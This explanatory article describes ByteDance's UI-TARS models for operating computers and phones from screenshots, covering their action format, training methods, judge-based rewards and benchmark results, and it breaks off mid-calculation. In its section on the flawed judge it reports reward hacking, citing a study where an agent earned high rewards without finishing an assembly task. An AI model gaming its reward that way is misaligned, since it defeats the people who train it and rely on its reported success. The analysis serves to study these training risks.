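# UI-TARS: ByteDance's open models for operating computers and phones from screenshots

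## What UI-TARS is and how it turns a screenshot into a click

UI-TARS is a family of AI models that operate computers and phones through the screen. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, presented UI-TARS in January 2025, UI-TARS-1.5 in April and UI-TARS-2 in September. The name comes from TARS, the robot in the film *Interstellar*. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to find a flight. The model takes the instruction and a screenshot, writes a short passage of reasoning, and outputs one action, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. A separate program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done.

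A program that carries out tasks by operating windows, buttons and text fields as a person would is called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent. This approach is useful because plenty of software has no interface for other programs to call, or keeps it closed, but nearly all of it has a screen. UI-TARS is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, so the "click" it produces is a line of text with two numbers in it.

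Comparisons of GUI agents often use OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop systems (Ubuntu, Windows and macOS). After each attempt, a script checks whether the agent completed the task.

### Agent frameworks and native agent models

Many GUI agents before UI-TARS were agent frameworks. Engineers took a general model, often OpenAI's GPT-4o, and used hand-written prompts and scripts to connect it to separate modules, one to locate elements on the screen and perhaps another to store what had happened so far. They did this because the general models of 2024 could describe a screen well enough but could not point at things on it. This skill, called grounding, means finding the screen coordinates of the element that an instruction refers to. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the first version, gives results for ScreenSpot, a test in which a model must hit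 a described element on a phone, desktop or web page. GPT-4o scored 18.3% alone and 81.4% with a separate locating model called UGround.

Another way around the problem was to give the model the text behind the page instead of a screenshot. An early version of Agent TARS, ByteDance's own browser agent, worked this way. Agent TARS (2025), the post announcing the beta, shows an example in which the software has reduced a web page to a numbered list, with "Sign up" as item 8 and "Log in" as item 9. The model replied with the number of the item to operate. Qin and colleagues object that such text differs between platforms, is long, and often requires system-level permissions to obtain.

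A native agent model is a single model trained to go from screenshot to action, with no separate planner, element locator or hand-written workflow. Qin and colleagues argue for it mainly by listing the problems with frameworks that combine such parts. When an app changes its layout, somebody has to rewrite the framework's prompts and rules. A framework can fail at the same task repeatedly without improving, because its failures rarely lead to updates in the underlying model's parameters. An inconsistency in one module can disrupt all the others, and finding the fault usually takes an expert. A native model stores what it has learned in its parameters, so further training on new traces (recorded sequences of screenshots, thoughts and actions from attempts at tasks) updates perception, reasoning and pointing together.

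Training data for a native model is harder to get. Engineers can train a locating module on pictures of buttons, which are easy to collect, but a native model needs recordings of whole tasks that show the screen, reasoning and action together, and hardly anyone had made those. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that native models at the time often fell short in practical use.

ByteDance's later work further softens the argument for relying on screenshots alone. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes pure screen interaction as often insufficient for realistic work, and UI-TARS-2 can also use a terminal, files and external services through a set of tools called GUI-SDK. Agent TARS now has a mode that combines screenshots with the text structure of the page. The narrower claim that remains is that a single model should read the screen, decide what to do and locate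 where to click, whatever other tools it has.

### What ByteDance released and what it only described

| Version | Announced | Parameters | Base model | Weights for download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | January 2025 | 2B, 7B and 72B | Qwen2-VL | Yes |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| UI-TARS-1.5, full model | April 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No; researchers can ask for access |
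| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | 230B, of which 23B active | Seed-thinking-1.6 | No release found |

"B" stands for billions of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When a company publishes them, anyone can run or retrain the model on their own machine. The downloadable UI-TARS models are built on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, open vision-language models from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

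The first generation of UI-TARS is the most open. ByteDance Seed, the company's AI research division, lists five variants on its *UI-TARS-72B-SFT* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 2B model comes in one form, and the 7B and 72B models come in two: SFT, which was fine-tuned on examples, and DPO, which was further trained on pairs of right and wrong actions. ByteDance recommends the DPO variants.

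The name UI-TARS-1.5 covers two models, and only the smaller one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is openly available. According to the project's code repository page, ByteDance's *UI-TARS* (2025), the company open-sourced the 7B model, while researchers who want the "top-performing" UI-TARS-1.5 have to email a request. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced the "release and open-source availability" of UI-TARS-1.5, which could suggest that the full model is also free to download. The full model has a significant advantage over the 7B one in games, according to the repository page. The 7B model can be downloaded without approval, and its model card, ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-1.5 Model*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

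The repository page for UI-TARS-2 provides a technical report and a demonstration website but lists no weights. The model is also much larger than earlier versions. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the network's parameters, 23 billion out of 230 billion, are active for any given piece of text or image. This reduces computation, but a machine running the model still has to store all 230 billion.

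### One step of the loop

Suppose a task has reached its *n*th step. The model's input consists of the instruction, the text of all its earlier thoughts and actions, a few recent screenshots, and the screenshot of the screen as it now stands. From these the model generates a thought and then an action. Qin and colleagues write *o* for an observation (a screenshot), *t* for a thought and *a* for an action, and describe the step as a probability:

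P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, t₁, a₁, …, (oₙ₋ᵢ, tₙ₋ᵢ, aₙ₋ᵢ) for i = 1 to N, oₙ)

Shortened, this is P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, history, oₙ), the probability of a particular thought and action given the instruction, what has happened so far and the current screen. The model writes the thought first and then an action that depends on it, so the expression splits into two factors, P(tₙ | instruction, history, oₙ) × P(aₙ | instruction, history, oₙ, tₙ). A thought might be a breakdown of the task into parts, a note that one part is complete, or a remark that the last click had no effect and something else is worth trying. ByteDance taught the model to write these thoughts by adding them to recorded action sequences.

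N is the number of past screenshots kept in the input. Qin and colleagues set it to 5 in their tests, so the formula, taken literally, gives the model six images, the current one and the five before it. The number is capped because images use many tokens, the small units in which a model reads its input. The paper mentions a typical limit of 32,000 tokens, and the developers of Agent TARS estimate up to 5,000 for one detailed image. At that rate, six screenshots take up 30,000 tokens, and a fifty-step task that kept every screenshot would need 250,000.

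Thoughts and actions stay in the input from the first step to the last, while screenshots drop out after a few steps. If a price appears on the screen at step 2 and the model needs it at step 12, the price has to be in one of the thoughts, or the model has to navigate back to the page. UI-TARS-2 instead keeps recent steps in full in its working memory and compressed summaries of earlier ones in its episodic memory. The formula in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* becomes P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, Wₙ, oₙ, Eₙ), where W is working memory and E is episodic memory. The input no longer has to include the complete text of a long task, though a summary can still leave out the price.

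The actions come from a fixed list. In the first version it has fourteen entries:

| Where | Actions |
|---|---|
| All devices | Click(x, y), Type(content), Scroll(x, y, direction), Drag(x1, y1, x2, y2), CallUser(), Wait(), Finished() |
| Desktop only | Hotkey(key), LeftDouble(x, y), RightSingle(x, y) |
| Mobile only | LongPress(x, y), PressBack(), PressHome(), PressEnter() |

LeftDouble is a double-click, and RightSingle is a right-click. A phone tap and a desktop click are both called Click, so that what the model learns on one device can carry over to another.

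Two terminal actions, Finished() and CallUser(), stop the loop. Finished() marks the task as complete, but the model's judgement may be wrong, so OSWorld uses a script to check the outcome. CallUser() hands control back to the person, and Qin and colleagues intend it for moments such as a login or an authentication request. The handover happens only if the model chooses CallUser() over the other thirteen actions, and nothing in the action list stops it from typing a password it finds on the screen.

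ByteDance's repository supplies three prompt templates: one for computers, one for phones, and one called GROUNDING, which lets developers get an action without the accompanying thought. GROUNDING suits tests of pointing accuracy, where reasoning about the wider task doesn't help.

### From a predicted point to a pixel

The first version of UI-TARS outputs relative coordinates, that is, positions as a share of the screen's width and height. Qin and colleagues use the example of a red "Submit" button in the top right corner. Suppose that the model answers with the point (900, 80), on a scale that runs from 0 to 1,000 along each side. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels the software computes:

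- x = 900 ÷ 1000 × 1920 = 1728
- y = 80 ÷ 1000 × 1080 = 86.4, which rounds to 86

The mouse goes to pixel (1728, 86), counted from the top left. On a larger screen of 2560 by 1440 pixels, the same model output gives pixel (2304, 115), which is still on the button if the layout has scaled in proportion. The advantage of relative coordinates is that the model doesn't need the screen's resolution.

Small icons require precise clicks. Qin and colleagues mention icons of 10 by 10 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. One unit on the scale of 1,000 is 1.92 pixels wide, so such an icon is about five units across. A model that aims at the centre misses the icon if it is off by three units to the side, or 0.3% of the screen's width.

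UI-TARS-1.5-7B instead uses absolute coordinates, which count pixels in the image, as does its base model, Qwen2.5-VL. ByteDance warns developers about the change at the top of the repository page. Given the full-size screenshot, the model would output (1728, 86) for the same button, with no conversion needed. If the software shrank the screenshot to 1280 by 720 pixels first, the output would be about (1152, 58), and the software would have to multiply both numbers by 1.5 to find the position on the real screen.

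Mixing up the two conventions makes the agent click in the wrong place. A program written for the first version would treat 1728 as thousandths of the screen width and send the mouse to x = 3318, far beyond the right edge of the screen. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model can't locate targets, when the error is in the line of code that converts the coordinates.

### The programs that do the clicking

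A model that has output Click(900, 80) has not yet moved anything. ByteDance offers two free programs that supply the missing half.

UI-TARS Desktop is an application for Windows and macOS. The project's page, *UI-TARS Desktop* (2025), describes it as a way to control a computer in natural language, and its demonstrations include looking up the weather and posting a tweet. The application works through components called operators. The computer operator moves the mouse and types on the user's own machine, while the browser operator works inside Chrome, Edge or Firefox. A remote operator gave users a computer or browser elsewhere to control, as a free trial. UI-TARS Desktop's *Quick Start* set the end of that service for 20 August 2025 and directed people who wanted to continue to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The guide also warns that some tasks may fail on a machine with more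 than one monitor.

On a Mac, the user has to grant the application two permissions. Screen Recording lets it capture what is on display, and Accessibility lets it operate other programs. These permissions are broad enough that an application meant to fill in a spreadsheet could also read an open email and click "Send".

Agent TARS is the more general of the two programs. It also began as a desktop application, which ByteDance released as a preview on 18 March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance launches Agent TARS, an open-source AI automation agent*, the preview ran only on macOS and worked best with Anthropic's Claude. Users needed their own access keys for a model and a search service. The preview could browse the web, run commands and handle files. Despite the similar name, it was incompatible with UI-TARS Desktop.

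In June 2025 the developers rebuilt it as a command-line tool with a web page as its display. One reason they give is that the new form takes up less space because it needs no bundled browser. They also note that it had already gone through 35 versions, compared with nine for the desktop application, and that it can run without a display, which allows automatic testing. Before that, the team had to evaluate the program by hand.

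The rebuilt version controls the browser in one of three ways: through the text structure of the page, through screenshots with a model such as UI-TARS, or through both. The developers compare the first two on a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle meant to block programs. The text-only method had no access to the picture and failed after a long detour. With screenshots, the model needed three actions: clicking the input field, typing the five-character code, and clicking the button to check it. The demonstration shows why a page's text can be useless when the information is in an image, but it is a single example on a page built for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often either method works in general.

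Agent TARS is an agent framework of the kind Qin and colleagues criticised. Its developers devote much of their announcement to the hand-built code that decides what the model sees. They estimate that a research task with 5,000 tokens of results per step would overflow a 128,000-token context window at step 26, so the program keeps different amounts of text and images in context. Agent TARS can use UI-TARS or other models.

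Neither program has to run the model on the user's own computer, so screenshots may be sent elsewhere. In UI-TARS Desktop, the user enters a server address and an access key to connect to the model. The guide describes two set-ups, one with UI-TARS-1.5-7B on a rented Hugging Face server and one with Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, a model that ByteDance hosts on Volcano Engine. Both send a picture of whatever is on the screen to a remote machine at every step. The "local" operator moves the mouse on the user's own computer but doesn't necessarily run the model there. The project page advertised "fully local processing", which is true only if the user also runs the model on their own hardware.

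*GUIGuard* (2026), which proposes filtering private information on the device before anything leaves it, also says that open models across the field usually lag behind closed ones, and that this pushes most users towards remote services that require them to upload sensitive screenshots.

Session records can also leave the user's machine. UI-TARS Desktop's *Settings Configuration Guide* explains how to upload reports to a storage server the user chooses. The server returns a public link, and the guide notes that the upload interface has no authentication. Agent TARS saves its session replays on the user's machine unless the user configures a server for them.

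Users who want to keep their screenshots on their own hardware need a machine with enough memory to hold the model. In the common format of two bytes per parameter, the 7B models need about 14 gigabytes for the weights alone, which a good gaming graphics card can provide. The 72B model needs about 144 gigabytes, which takes several data-centre cards. Users cannot run the full UI-TARS-1.5 or UI-TARS-2 themselves because there are no weights to download.

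## How the models were trained, from recorded clicks to reinforcement learning

Training a native model requires recordings of whole tasks, which were scarce when ByteDance began. In open datasets, Qin and colleagues found 14.8 million labelled elements for pointing from web pages, 2.5 million from phones and 1.1 million from desktops. For whole tasks, they found 145,000 traces from phones, 6,400 from the web and none from desktops. ByteDance therefore had annotators carry out tasks on PCs with a recording tool running. Those traces average 14.9 steps, compared with 7.1 for the open web traces. The company has not published how many it collected.

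### Screens, tutorials and added thoughts

The first UI-TARS models learned from about 50 billion tokens of data. For the part that concerns single screens, ByteDance used parsing software to collect screenshots along with the type, position and text of each element, and turned these records into exercises. The model had to describe one element or the whole screen, answer questions about it, or say what had changed between two consecutive screenshots and whether a click or keystroke had caused the change. To learn grounding, it had to locate the centre of an element from a description.

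ByteDance used tutorials to teach the models how people get things done. It started from MINT and OmniCorpus, two large public collections of web pages with text and images. Only a small fraction of these pages teach software use, so the team used a simple text classifier to pick out likely tutorials and a language model to remove pages selected by mistake, repeating both steps for several rounds. They then removed duplicates and advertisements and had a language model rewrite the text, which left about 6 million tutorials averaging 510 text tokens and 3.3 images each.

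Recorded traces still showed only what a person did, such as clicking "File", and not the reasoning behind it. ByteDance first added this reasoning with a method called ActRe. A vision-language model received the instruction, the history and the person's next action, and wrote a thought leading up to that action.

Qin and colleagues point out that this method has a weakness, because a model that already knows the correct action can justify it without identifying the reason for it. Suppose someone opened the "File" menu because the export button on the toolbar was greyed out. The model may write "To export the document, I'll open the File menu", which fits the click but doesn't mention the greyed-out button. A model trained on many such thoughts could learn to produce sensible-sounding text that has little to do with choosing the action.

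To address this, the team hid the recorded action from an early version of UI-TARS and had it generate several pairs of thought and action from only the instruction, the history and the current screen. The team kept a thought if its action matched the recorded one. A match is better evidence that the thought leads to the action, because the model had to choose the action without seeing it first. It isn't proof, since bad reasoning can still produce the right action by luck. The method also yields no thoughts for steps where every attempt fails, and good reasoning may matter most at those steps.

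### Learning from its own mistakes

Even with thoughts added, human recordings rarely show anyone recovering when something goes wrong, because annotators try to do each task correctly. An agent trained on them may keep clicking a button that doesn't work.

ByteDance addressed this by running the model on hundreds of virtual PCs. In each round, the current model attempted a set of tasks. Simple rules removed traces with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing. A vision-language model then scored the rest and removed those below a threshold. People reviewed some of the remaining traces, found the step where an error occurred, and kept only the part before it. The team retrained the model on the surviving traces, had annotators revise or extend the task list, and started again.

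Annotators also corrected errors in two ways. In *error correction*, they replaced the wrong thought and action with the right ones. In *post-reflection*, they left the error in place and wrote the step that should follow it. For example, if the model closed a page instead of bookmarking it, error correction would replace that step with a click on the bookmark button, while post-reflection would add a step acknowledging that the page was closed and reopening it. The training loss included only the corrected steps, so the model didn't learn to imitate the mistakes.

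Ordinary fine-tuning makes the corrected action more likely but ignores the wrong one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. For a situation *s*, a corrected action *a′* and a wrong action *a*, it minimises the average of this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(a′|s) / π_SFT(a′|s)] − β log [π(a|s) / π_SFT(a|s)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an action, and π_SFT is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities.

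Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the right click a probability of 0.10 and the wrong one 0.60, and take β = 0.5. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Later in training, both probabilities are 0.30. The right click's probability has tripled and the wrong one's has halved, so the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (log 3 − log 0.5), or about 0.90. Since σ(0.90) is about 0.71, the loss has dropped to about 0.34.

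DPO was the last of three training phases. The first used all the data except the human corrections, and the second used a high-quality selection that included them. On OSWorld, with a budget of 15 steps, DPO raised the 72B model's score from 18.8% to 22.7%, or about 14 more tasks out of 369. The 7B model gained only one point, from 17.7% to 18.7%. Qin and colleagues conclude that the wrong actions help the model tell good choices from poor ones, though the difference between the two sizes suggests the benefit depends heavily on the model.

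### Whether thinking first helps

Qin and colleagues tested whether thoughts improve the model's actions by prompting the 7B model to answer with a thought and an action, or with an action alone. They used three benchmarks whose training data the model had seen: Multimodal Mind2Web for websites, and AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey for phones. With one answer per step, thinking made the results slightly worse. The paper attributes this to thoughts that refer to things that aren't on the screen, which can lead to wrong actions. With 16 or 64 sampled answers per step, thinking improved the results.

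The result with many samples has limited practical meaning. The paper attributes it to the greater chance that the right action is among the samples, but an agent in use has to choose one action to take.

On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark for which UI-TARS had no training data, thinking significantly helped both the 7B and the 72B model when they gave a single answer. Qin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity, arguing that habit is enough for known tasks and reasoning helps with new ones. That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in what they test. The three familiar ones compare single steps with a recording, whereas AndroidWorld requires the agent to finish a task on a live emulator, where it can notice a mistake and recover. Thinking may help with long tasks whether or not the apps are familiar.

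### What ByteDance disclosed about UI-TARS-1.5

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. ByteDance Seed credits this technique for the improved reasoning of UI-TARS-1.5, which it calls a preview of UI-TARS 2.0. In its announcement, it describes games as a good training ground because they demand common sense more than specialist knowledge. The announcement omits the algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training tasks, the amount of training, and scores from before and after, so readers can't tell from it how much reinforcement learning contributed.

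Outsiders can, however, continue training the downloadable 7B model. Fanbin Lu and colleagues did so with ARPO, a method that reuses past experience. According to Hugging Face's *ARPO_UITARS1.5_7B*, the model's OSWorld score at 15 steps rose from 23.5% to 29.9%, and its score on a subset of 128 tasks rose from 68.7% to 83.9%. These gains amount to about 19 more tasks in the subset and about 24 in the full test, so most of the improvement seems to be within the subset. They also trained the model on OSWorld, so the result is weak evidence about other software.

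### How UI-TARS-2 gathers its data

ByteDance disclosed much more about UI-TARS-2. The team began with the training data of both earlier versions and found that it covered too little Chinese-language software and included too many actions without stated reasons. In a pilot study, annotators tried to explain their recorded actions afterwards, but this failed because they could hardly reconstruct what they had been thinking.

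The team then installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to talk while they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices attempted unfamiliar ones through trial and error and web searches. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, and the software matched it to the clicks. The transcripts recorded the annotators' actual reasons as they worked, which neither of the earlier methods could do. Language models were then used to tidy the transcripts into coherent reasoning and to "enrich" them, so the model did not receive the annotators' exact words.

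Annotators also worked alongside the latest version of UI-TARS-2 in a virtual machine. At each step, the model proposed thoughts and actions, and the annotator accepted one or wrote a better one. The resulting data covers situations that the model gets into but that are missing from recordings of skilled people.

All of this feeds a repeating cycle with three stages. Continual pre-training gives the model broad knowledge, supervised fine-tuning teaches it from good examples, and reinforcement learning lets it practise. After each round, the newest model produces more traces, and a check labels each one as good enough or not. Good traces go into the fine-tuning data and the others into pre-training, where ByteDance considers rougher material acceptable. If a failed attempt passes the check, it becomes an example for the next model to copy.

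### Tasks and rewards

For reinforcement learning, the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes three main kinds of practice:

| Practice | Where the tasks come from | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Questions built from Wikipedia and linked pages, with obvious clues removed | GPT-4o compares the answer with a reference answer |
| Operating websites | Tasks that models wrote for 690 websites | UI-TARS-2 judges the attempt |
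| Browser games | Public games and new ones that language models programmed | A script reads the score, level or remaining lives |

In one question, the agent has to find a band's record label, given only details such as the members' home towns. It has to do this by reading screens, without a search tool. The website tasks exclude any site that requires a login, so the model can't have practiced with private accounts in these tasks.

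Scripts score attempts at the games, and answers to the search questions can be checked against known ones. Website tasks have neither scripts nor known answers, so ByteDance also trained UI-TARS-2 to judge attempts at them. It reads the full text of an attempt and the last five screenshots, then outputs a score for success. On 300 human-labelled attempts, its F1 score as a judge was 83.8.

F1 combines precision, the share of attempts marked successful that really succeeded, and recall, the share of real successes that the judge recognised. ByteDance doesn't publish them separately but says that false positives, failures marked as successes, were relatively common. For example, a precision of 75% and a recall of 95% would give an F1 of 2 × 0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 + 0.95) = 0.838. At that precision, one in four rewarded attempts would be a failure.

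### Adapting PPO to long tasks

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the model. PPO relies on a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. Choices that turn out better than predicted become more likely. The measure of "better than predicted" is called the advantage, and for token *t* it is a weighted sum:

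Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the reward at one token plus the change in the value model's prediction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later events.

Long outputs cause trouble here because the reward arrives only at the end. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced the trouble to two causes. First, engineers usually start the value model as a copy of a reward model, which gives low scores to unfinished answers. Early tokens then look better than predicted, and the language model learns to write short answers. Second, the usual λ of 0.95 shrinks the final reward at each step back through the output, so after 100 tokens its weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

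UI-TARS-2 adopts a remedy for each. *Value pretraining* trains the value model on attempts by a fixed version of the agent, with λ = 1 so that nothing fades, before the agent itself starts to change. ByteDance had seen value predictions that often ran opposite to the actual rewards, and it reports consistently higher rewards with this extra stage. *Length-adaptive advantage estimation*, which comes from *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), makes λ depend on the output's length *l* in tokens:

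λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

- For 200 tokens, λ = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.
- For 10,000 tokens, λ = 1 − 1/500 = 0.998.

The weights in the sum add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is always 5% of the length (10 in the first case and 500 in the second). An event 1,000 tokens later still has 13.5% of its full weight with λ = 0.998, but almost none with λ = 0.95.

The clearest evidence for these changes comes from mathematics. In *VAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter model with all the changes scored 60 on AIME 2024, a school competition. It scored 45 without the length formula and 11 without value pretraining. For screen tasks, ByteDance shows that PPO beat GRPO, a simpler method that replaces the value model with the average reward of several attempts at the same task. ByteDance doesn't test the length formula separately on screen tasks.

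With practice, the agent's thoughts became shorter on the GUI tasks, and it needed fewer steps on the website tasks. In games, its thoughts lengthened when the difficulty rose and shortened as it mastered the new level. ByteDance suggests that once the agent can predict the right click, long deliberation brings no extra reward. This fits the earlier finding that thinking adds little on familiar tasks.

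### Merging the specialists, and what practice added

Training on all these tasks at once proved unstable and expensive. ByteDance instead trained separate specialists for searching, websites, games and the GUI-SDK tools, all from the same fine-tuned model, and averaged their parameters:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …, where the weights α are not negative and add up to 1

If a parameter is 0.20 in one specialist and 0.30 in another, averaging them with equal weights gives 0.25. This can work because models that start from the same point tend to stay close enough that values between theirs are usable. ByteDance says the merged model nearly matches the best specialist in each area. It also tried training one model on searches both with and without the extra tools. That model beat one trained only on the screen, even on screen-only tasks, but training it took more resources than merging. A later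 GUI agent was trained differently. According to Hugging Face's *UI Venus 2 9b*, specialists taught a single model as it made its own attempts.

ByteDance compares the final round's fine-tuned model with the model after reinforcement learning:

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 10.5% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6 | 73.3 | 8.7 | 13.5% |
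| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7 | 88.2 | 4.5 | 5.4% |
| 15 browser games (human = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 | 15.5 | 35.0% |

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives the OSWorld gain as "nearly 10.5%" and the AndroidWorld gain as "over 8.7%" in the same sentence. The first is relative and the second is in percentage points, so a reader would wrongly conclude that OSWorld improved more.

Most of the practice was in a browser, so the gains on desktop and phone tasks suggest that the skills carried over. Scores rose most on the games, but these come from ByteDance's own pool, and scores fell in three of the fifteen. The "before" column also reflects some reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning data already included good traces from earlier models trained that way. The table therefore shows only what the last round added, and the total effect could be larger.

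### Why a flawed judge still worked

ByteDance says it succeeded with an unreliable judge because failed attempts contain many correct steps. When the judge wrongly passes such an attempt, the reward for the good steps outweighs the reward for the bad ones. If an agent takes nine sensible steps and then saves the file in the wrong folder, a false positive encourages all ten steps, including the one that made the task fail. By the same reasoning, a perfect judge would do harm by discouraging the nine good steps. ByteDance reports no experiment that measures either effect.

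A simpler explanation needs no assumption about steps. Let FP be the share of failures that the judge passes and FN the share of successes that it rejects. The average reward is 1 − FN for a success and FP for a failure, so the difference is J = 1 − FP − FN. With FP = 0.30 and FN = 0.05, successes average 0.95, failures average 0.30, and J is 0.65. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning with GRPO goes in the right direction when J is above zero and in the wrong direction when J is below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also finds that J scales the learning signal. UI-TARS-2 uses PPO, but its rewards still favour success on average if the judge passes successes more often than failures.

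Experiments on programming tasks support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with deliberate errors in the rewards. The best average test score was 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.905 with 30% false positives and 5% false negatives. It dropped to 0.781 only when both rates reached 50%. Nearly all the settings were run only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

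Those errors, however, occurred randomly at fixed rates, so a model couldn't learn to exploit them. A real judge tends to fail in particular situations, which the agent can learn to bring about. Raising the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged an agent in a simulated nut-assembly task and often reported success too early. The agent learned to collect high rewards without ever completing the assembly.

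ByteDance reports that manual inspection found no "substantial signs of reward hacking", and suggests that judges work better for agents than for general text because task completion is concrete. That can't be the whole explanation, because nut assembly is just as concrete. The judge's design also leaves room for reward hacking. In a 30-step attempt, it receives no screenshots of the first 25 steps, only the agent's own text. *ZeroGUI* (2025), which also trained GUI agents with a model as judge, hid the agent's responses from the judge because they could cause false positives, which it found did more damage than false negatives.

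The OSWorld gain is the best evidence in ByteDance's favor. Scripts determine those scores, so a model that had mainly learned to get high marks from its judge should not have improved there. But 47.5 is the score of the finished model, which merges several specialists, some of them trained with more reliable rewards. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the website training, which relied on the flawed judge.

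The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem how to keep a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time. A direct test would compare the judge's false-positive rate on attempts from early and late in training, since a rising rate would suggest that the agent was learning to exploit the judge. ByteDance published a single F1 score and doesn't say which stage of training the 300 traces came from.

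## Results against Operator and Claude, and how far they hold

ByteDance announced the first UI-TARS with scores above those of Anthropic's Claude, which had gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. For the two later versions, it also reported higher scores than Operator, an OpenAI agent whose underlying model usually appears in tables as OpenAI CUA (computer-using agent). These are the main claims, in percent except for the games:

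| Announced | Test | Step budget | UI-TARS | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OSWorld | 15 | 22.7 (72B) | – | 14.9 |
| January 2025 | OSWorld | 50 | 24.6 (72B) | – | 22.0 |
| April 2025 | OSWorld | 100 | 42.5 (full 1.5) | 36.4 | 28 (Claude 3.7) |
| April 2025 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Single clicks | 61.6 (full 1.5) | 23.4 | 27.7 (Claude 3.7) |
| September 2025 | OSWorld | Not stated | 47.5 (UI-TARS-2) | 42.9 (CUA-o3) | 43.9 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
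| September 2025 | Online-Mind2Web | Not stated | 88.2 (UI-TARS-2) | 71.0 (CUA-o3) | – |
| September 2025 | 15 browser games (human = 100) | Not stated | 59.8 (UI-TARS-2) | 24.7 | 21.6 |

The January figures come from Qin and colleagues, the April ones from the model card on Hugging Face, and the September ones from the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*. ScreenSpot-Pro is a harder version of ScreenSpot that uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In April, ByteDance also reported that UI-TARS-1.5 scored below OpenAI CUA on WebVoyager, another set of web tasks, by 84.8 to 87.

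The January paper doesn't include results for OpenAI's Operator, probably because Operator came out the same month. The omission matters because the paper claimed the best OSWorld result to date, while Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard puts the January version of Operator at 32.6% with 50 steps, eight points above UI-TARS with the same number of steps.

### The free model and the announced one

The April scores are for the unreleased full UI-TARS-1.5. For the downloadable UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model card gives 27.5 on OSWorld, compared with 42.5 for the full model, and 49.6 on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 61.6. The OSWorld gap is about 55 of the 369 tasks. By ByteDance's own numbers, the 7B model roughly tied with Claude 3.7 on OSWorld and was nine points behind OpenAI CUA.

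It was still far ahead of Operator and Claude at pointing to items on the screen. A developer therefore gets most of the advertised advantage for free if they need a model to find buttons, but not if they need it to complete whole tasks.

Microsoft tested the free model on websites. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, compared it with OpenAI's computer-use-preview and with Fara-7B, Microsoft's own small web agent. Each agent had up to 100 steps per task, and the scores are averages of three runs:

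| Test | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OpenAI computer-use-preview | Fara-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 66.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 31.3 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 11.6 | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| WebTailBench | 19.5 | 25.7 | 38.4 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored lower than OpenAI's model on all four benchmarks. Microsoft had an interest in Fara-7B doing well, built WebTailBench, and is a large investor in OpenAI, but the result agrees with ByteDance's own OSWorld figures. The free model cost about 8 cents to run per WebVoyager task, compared with 91 cents for OpenAI's.

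The Online-Mind2Web row also shows that scores on live websites are hard to compare between tables. OpenAI's agent gets 42.9 here and 71 in ByteDance's tables, perhaps because the two companies tested different versions of it, on different dates, with different judging. Judging alone can change a score a lot. On WebVoyager, a language model passed 73.5% of Fara-7B's attempts, while human annotators from the company Browserbase arrived at 62%.

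### How the January lead depends on the step budget

UI-TARS-72B led Claude by 7.8 points, or about 29 tasks, with 15 steps and by 2.6 points, or about 10 tasks, with 50. The extra 35 steps raised Claude's score by 7.1 points and that of UI-TARS by only 1.9. Both comparisons are fair because the two systems had the same step limit, but few users would stop an agent after 15 actions, so the 50-step result is a better guide to practical use.

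A lead of 2.6 points is also small enough to be luck. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is:

√( p(1 − p) / n )

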